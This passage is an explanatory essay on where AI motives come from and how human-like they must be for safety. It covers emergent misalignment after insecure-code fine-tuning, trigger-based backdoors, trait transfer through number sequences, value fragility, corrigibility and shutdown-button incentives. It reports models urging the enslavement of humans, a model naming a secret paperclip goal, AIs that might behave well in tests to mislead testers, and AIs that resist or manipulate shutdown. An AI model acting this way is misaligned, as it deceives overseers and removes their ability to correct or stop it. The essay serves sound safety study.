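Evidence also comes from inside the networks, where researchers have found patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm and secrecy. The sarcasm pattern appears both when a model processes text about sarcastic people and when the Assistant is being sarcastic. When researchers strengthen the pattern, the Assistant becomes more sarcastic. However, researchers may more easily recognise patterns that models learn from human text than patterns that models develop later. If so, this method would make models look more human than they are.

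If the theory is right, language models take on both good and bad motives from human writing. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. The Assistant is also an AI, and many fictional AIs are murderous. In one test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Heylighen had conceded that commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment might be the only thing in a model's training that would lead it towards a paperclip disaster, and there are now many such commentaries. Developers could add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs during pretraining made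 the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made it behave worse.

It is less clear whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role it might one day drop. Marks and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth. They note that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from imitating people. Much longer reinforcement learning might therefore give a language model additional goals that belong to no character.

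One experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's preferences belong only to the Assistant character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it landed heads or request a program to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of this test, the version that had only been through pretraining usually gave each result about an equal chance. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the model writes even in another voice. That could mean that something besides the character has preferences, or that the character's traits have spread to the other voices the model writes.

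### What flawed code did to a helpful assistant

The best-known evidence for the persona theory was found by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. But it also recommended that AI enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

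To measure this, the researchers asked the model eight open questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. After the same training, the more capable GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models hardly ever did.

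Training a model on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training it to comply with harmful requests or training it on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. The persona theory predicts the last result, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in a model that had been pretrained but not safety-trained, so it isn't a by-product of safety training.

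Optimists can point out that the model seems to have learned a human idea of bad character, in which someone who would secretly sabotage your code might also wish you harm in other ways. If bad traits go together, good ones may too. OpenAI's experiment with training for beneficial traits supports this, since the model trained on those traits only in conversations about health also behaved better elsewhere.

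Pessimists can answer that 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to undo much of a large company's safety work, and that the result surprised even the researchers. The result is also a problem for Heylighen's argument, because the model kept its knowledge of the world while many of its answers showed the opposite of conventional values. However, Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse rather than directed at any goal. A model that praises tyranny in one answer and gives harmless advice in the next isn't obviously trying to achieve anything.

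Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that these models have acquired an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on flawed code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, then asked 822 questions with plausible harmful answers. For each question, they measured how similar the original model's internal activity was to its average activity on the training examples. The less similar it was, the less harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Turning advice into code, or code into advice, without changing its content roughly halved the rate of misbehaviour.

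Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil. On average, the harmfulness of these models' answers had almost no correlation with similarity to the flawed code. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour to similar questions, whereas a model that had taken on an evil character would behave badly whatever the question.

But the correlations behind that average range from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so models don't play evil characters consistently either. Li and colleagues have a good case against the simple story in which a model turns evil all at once. The persona theory also allows the Assistant's character to vary with the situation, though. If the character can change from one question to the next, the theory is much harder to refute, but it also predicts less.

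Another experiment is harder to explain with any theory based on the meaning of human writing. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misbehave by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misbehave. It's hard to imagine what sort of person those numbers would suggest, so a model must be able to pick up some tendencies in other ways.

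### How closely models' values match people's

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of what people care about. They asked each model 150,000 questions and scored the answers on ten basic values, including power, tradition and benevolence. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, whereas we might expect them to resemble a cross-section of humanity if they simply absorbed the values in human writing. Most models differed more from the country closest to them than the two most different countries differed from each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values also become more alike as the models get larger.

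Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that turns models into stable, controllable tools. If so, developers' choices have moved models far from the average writer. The narrow range of each model's answers is less surprising given that one person taking the survey many times would also vary much less than a whole country. Also, the people who answer surveys aren't the people who wrote most of the internet.

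Models can also agree with people about right and wrong but apply that knowledge in odd ways. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. People and models rated all 68 sentences for morality and for grammar. People's moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, but those of many models, mostly open ones, were more closely correlated.

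| Model | Moral ratings: correlation with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of two sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult," which is grammatically correct, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

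In another test, Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked models to rate the object's economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings followed the morality of the action (0.73) much more closely than the object's price (0.24). Some closed models made this mistake too, although none had confused morality with grammar. But Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with shop prices rather than people's guesses, and people might also overvalue a watch they associate with a good deed.

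The moral ratings were nearly perfect, and bad grammar hardly affected them. So these models can identify what people approve of, but moral approval also affects the models' ratings of qualities that people would judge separately. A model like this could pass a test of moral knowledge and still surprise us when a decision involved several kinds of good.

Models do worse when they have to infer a person's values from their choices. Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and these doctors all happen to be in family medicine. A good assistant would look for another doctor who explains things, while a poor one would look for another family doctor. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed models between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user. The option the user preferred always had the same moral value, such as avoiding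 harm, and the same superficial feature, such as formal language. Then they offered one option with only the value and another with only the feature, and asked the models which the user would choose.

The nine models picked the option with the value only 30 per cent of the time on average, and all did worse than chance. Seeing more examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and so did models that reasoned step by step. Telling the models to look for the deeper value raised the average only to 33 per cent. But they were very accurate when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value was involved. They seem to have understood the values but failed to recognise them behind the user's choices.

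The examples fitted both explanations equally well, and some people may really care about formal language, so the models weren't exactly wrong. The test measures how models interpret a user and provides little evidence about their own motives. But it does illustrate a risk that a model trained on examples of good behaviour could learn a kind manner instead of kindness, because the two nearly always appear together in those examples. Training might produce different results, though, because the models in this test learned from examples in their instructions, without any change to their weights.

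### What models inherit, and how firmly

Models seem to inherit human moral judgements, ways of expressing emotion, and ideas about which traits go together. These affect what models do as well as what they write, as the examples of insecure code and panicky Pokémon play suggest. There is much less evidence that models inherit the drives behind human behaviour. A model can write about hunger without needing food. If it writes about wanting to survive, it could be repeating something people often write, or it could have a goal that it needs to survive to achieve. Better stories in the training data might help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

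The traits models inherit aren't very stable. Studies that Betley and colleagues review found that at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure to cause broad misbehaviour, and that a fairly small amount of training on good examples greatly reduced it. That is reassuring if developers notice the problem. But Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Tests without the trigger would have missed the misbehaviour. Instructions seem to have less effect on models than retraining does. Zhang and colleagues could shift some of a model's values by changing its instructions, but had to change its weights to shift others.

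Knowing human values can't be the same as holding them, because human values conflict. To predict a story about a swindler and a widow, a model has to know what both want, but it can't act on both sets of wishes. Its later training and its situation help determine which it acts on. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused most openly harmful requests, so it could evidently still recognise harm. Yet it sometimes recommended enslaving humans, which the original model never did, although both had been trained on the same condemnations of slavery.

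## How human-like an AI's motives must be for safety

People disagree with each other, so an AI's motives will differ from those of most people, whatever its developers do. Ana might want the town to spend its spare money on the library, while Ben wants a swimming pool. Most differences between an AI's motives and a person's are harmless, so we need to know how big a difference would be dangerous, and in what circumstances.

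### Value fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of helping a friend but not care whether the friend existed. Yudkowsky thought several omissions would be this bad, though not all. The general claim, *value fragility*, is that a world strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing people value.

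In a simple example, a hospital has £10 million to divide between medicine and staff. Neither is any use without the other, so people value the result at the product of the two amounts. An AI runs the budget and cares only about medicine.

| Medicine (£m) | Staff (£m) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the hospital starts in the top row, an AI that optimises mildly, by moving £2 million or £3 million into medicine, helps everyone. An AI that optimises completely spends the whole budget on medicine and leaves no staff to give it to the patients. It does this because the staff's wages could buy more medicine, not because it is hostile to them. Anyone who judged the AI by its early results would have thought that it wanted what they wanted.

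Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, resources are limited and the AI's goal omits at least one thing people care about. If the AI reaches a final state, everything its goal omits ends up at the lowest possible level. People end up worse off than when they started if some further conditions hold, including that the omitted things can get bad enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere. In one example, a website's recommendation system pursues advertising revenue and good-quality engagement. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices variety and the community's wellbeing.

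But ignoring the staff altogether is not a slight error. Grace has similarly argued that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of "slightly different". The harm depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Suppose instead that the AI cares about both goods but gives medicine too much weight. If it maximises medicine squared times staff, it will spend about £6.7 million on medicine, and people will get 22.2, or 89 per cent of the best possible value. If it maximises twice the medicine plus the staff, it will again spend everything on medicine, because it hasn't learned that each good is useless without the other.

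Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how small a disastrous error in an AI's goals can be. Suppose an AI controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them, but gives its highest score to the one that makes two trains crash. With 20 switches, an AI could agree with people about all but one of over a million settings and still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. If an AI has passed a strict test of its values, they expect the most natural goals it could have to be good ones.

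The harm errors do also depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the score an AI maximises as an option's true value plus an error. The highest-scoring options will tend to have both high values and large errors in their favour. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that choosing the top score does little harm. But if huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options, the top scores will come mostly from errors, and pushing for a higher score will make things worse. A more powerful AI can consider more options, so it is more likely to find the rare ones with huge errors.

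### Whether the argument applies between people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether humans would pass the same test. One person might want as much happiness as possible and another as little suffering as possible. They would agree on almost every practical question today, such as whether to treat the sick, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Even two people who wanted bliss might disagree about which kind was best. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of perfect simulated experiences, which Yudkowsky would consider worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust even yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your mind.

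Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis, still in need of a defence, that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. A better answer is that AIs may differ from people far more than people differ from each other. That could well be true, but we would still need to know how much similarity is enough. Carlsmith thinks that many people, given total power, would do far better than fill the universe with paperclips.

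If value fragility applies between people, giving an AI human motives would not make it safe to put in charge of everything. People with different values live together partly because none of them can overpower all the rest, so Carlsmith suggests seeing the danger more as a problem of the balance of power than of values. A reader commented on the essay that if powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, which seems wrong.

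A balance of power among AIs would not by itself keep people safe, though. If one AI wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might keep each other in check and still leave no room for people. Even minds with the same motives as ours could be our rivals. People would be safe only if they, or AIs that cared about them, had enough power to protect them.

### Following instructions instead of optimising the future

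Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI strange drives. They think these drives would make it want a world that is worthless to us, and that a superintelligent AI could bring that world about. In his November 2025 reply, Carlsmith grants that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it optimised for them hard enough, but he denies that we have to build an AI like that.

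Carlsmith borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A *sovereign* AI has such good values that people trust it to optimise the future even though it accepts no correction. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect motives, but it follows instructions, lets people change it or shut it down, and doesn't seize power. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over the world, although it would then do good things with it. He would rather avoid any takeover.

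A sovereign is safe only if it wants the right outcomes, whereas a corrigible AI's safety depends mostly on its attitude to particular actions, such as disobeying an instruction. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie today, even to avoid telling five tomorrow. Similarly, an AI with the right attitude to instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then never obey another.

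*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some support for this distinction. It proves that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers give it an impractical amount of information about what they want. In the paper's model the danger comes from competence, since an untrained robot that moves at random will only fall over. The proof doesn't cover AIs trained to choose particular kinds of action, for example by imitating people. But Marklund and colleagues note that goals about outcomes are what would let an AI do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. Avoiding such goals entirely would mean giving up much of what people want from superintelligence.

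Carlsmith compares strange motives in an AI to the strange ways image classifiers (programs that label pictures) recognise cats. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so that a classifier mislabels it, even though any person would still see a cat. The program evidently doesn't recognise cats the way we do, but it is still reliable enough to be useful, even on many photographs unlike those it was trained on. This difference would matter more if the program had to produce the most cat-like image possible, because it would then be searching for extreme cases. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat, because the AI has to notice that an action is forbidden and reject it, not find the most obedient action possible.

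Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI might still be honest in every situation it meets. Two honest people can disagree about whether an evasive answer counts as a lie, and we may still trust both of them with our savings. Carlsmith says pessimists have argued, though not very rigorously, that value is fragile, but he has seen no similar argument that corrigibility is fragile. Such an argument would have to show that an AI with slightly different rules, but identical behaviour in training, would probably seize power.

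The comparison with classifiers is only partly reassuring. A classifier that mislabels a cat does little damage, and Carlsmith agrees that an AI that might destroy the world would have to be far more reliable. He also considers it a serious risk that advanced AI would behave well in tests to mislead the people testing it, which classifiers don't do.

### Where refusals might fail

Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a difficult goal may find harmful options that its refusals don't cover. For example, an AI that won't lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths, and one that won't resist being shut down might build another AI that will. A long list of prohibitions may not help much if there are thousands of ways to gain power.

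It is also hard to decide how strong a refusal should be. An AI with a weak rule against lying might break it for a large enough reward. An AI with an absolute rule might become so obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says might be a lie that it becomes useless. Strange motives make an AI's behavior even harder to predict. We can guess what an honest friend would do in a new situation by imagining ourselves there, but that won't work for an AI that cares about schmonesty. Carlsmith calls relying on such AIs "extremely scary", though he thinks it might work.

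Yudkowsky and Soares expect instruction-following to break down as AI becomes more capable. In excerpts from their book's online supplement, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), they argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that human restrictions are obstacles too. Training might also produce only a rough imitation of corrigibility, which could look fine until the AI became much more intelligent.

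Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a shutdown button. Suppose an AI expects a score of 10 for doing its job, or 8 for shutting down cleanly if someone presses the button. It will try to stop people from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 12, it will try to get them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Making both worth 10 solves the problem only until the job goes badly. If the AI then expects 7 for the job, it will want someone to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares say that mathematicians at their workshops tried to design an AI without these incentives, but nobody had a really good idea.

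Carlsmith suspects that work on this puzzle has focused too narrowly on AIs that always maximise a consistent score. An AI that simply obeys the order to shut down, without comparing outcomes, wouldn't have the problem. This seems a fair reply, but the underlying conflict remains, because people will want AIs that work hard towards distant results, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith concedes that the more powerfully an AI pursues a result, the more pressure it will put on its own refusals. Mazeika and colleagues also found that utility functions fit larger models' choices better, which is another reason not to dismiss the puzzle.

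Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI with no views about how the world should be. It would defer completely to its operators and not care whether they shut it down. Harms thinks that any other preferences, even good ones, would become distorted as the AI improved itself. Almost no human is this deferential, since people resist being killed or brainwashed. If Harms is right, some very human motives, such as the wish to stay alive, would make an AI more dangerous. But a completely deferential AI could still do harm if its operators told it to.

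### Power, reach and correction

The hospital's AI would be much less dangerous if people could correct it in time. If it moves £1 million a month from staff to medicine and the managers review the results monthly, they can tell it to stop when the value falls from 25 to 24 in the fourth month. If it could move all £8 million before the first review, the managers would find out only after every member of staff had gone, even though the AI's goal was the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep benefiting from an AI with an incomplete goal if they regularly update the goal. Their proof assumes that the AI doesn't waste resources, doesn't stop people from changing its goal, and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. A superintelligence might break the last two conditions, and a wide capability gap could also keep people from noticing problems.

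People can also limit how hard an AI optimises. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options rather than always taking the top one. With 20 railway switches, an AI that chose from its top 1 per cent of settings would pick the setting that causes the crash about once in 10,000 tries, instead of every time. That is still far too often for a railway, and the AI would also usually miss the best setting.

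How far ahead an AI's goals extend also matters, since an AI that cares only about this month's budget has little reason to spend years gaining control of a government. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial demand for AIs that optimise "all future galaxies", but even an AI with a ten-year goal could have reason to resist being shut down in the second year.

An AI with modest powers and short-term goals could have very strange motives and still be safe, as long as people can correct it. If nobody could stop an AI and it cared about the whole future, even ordinary human motives might not be good enough. Carlsmith hopes for AIs between these extremes, capable enough to help with safety research but not to take over easily. He wants to use their help to find a better way of shaping motives before anyone builds a superintelligence, whose refusals would have to hold in situations where nobody could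 safely test them.
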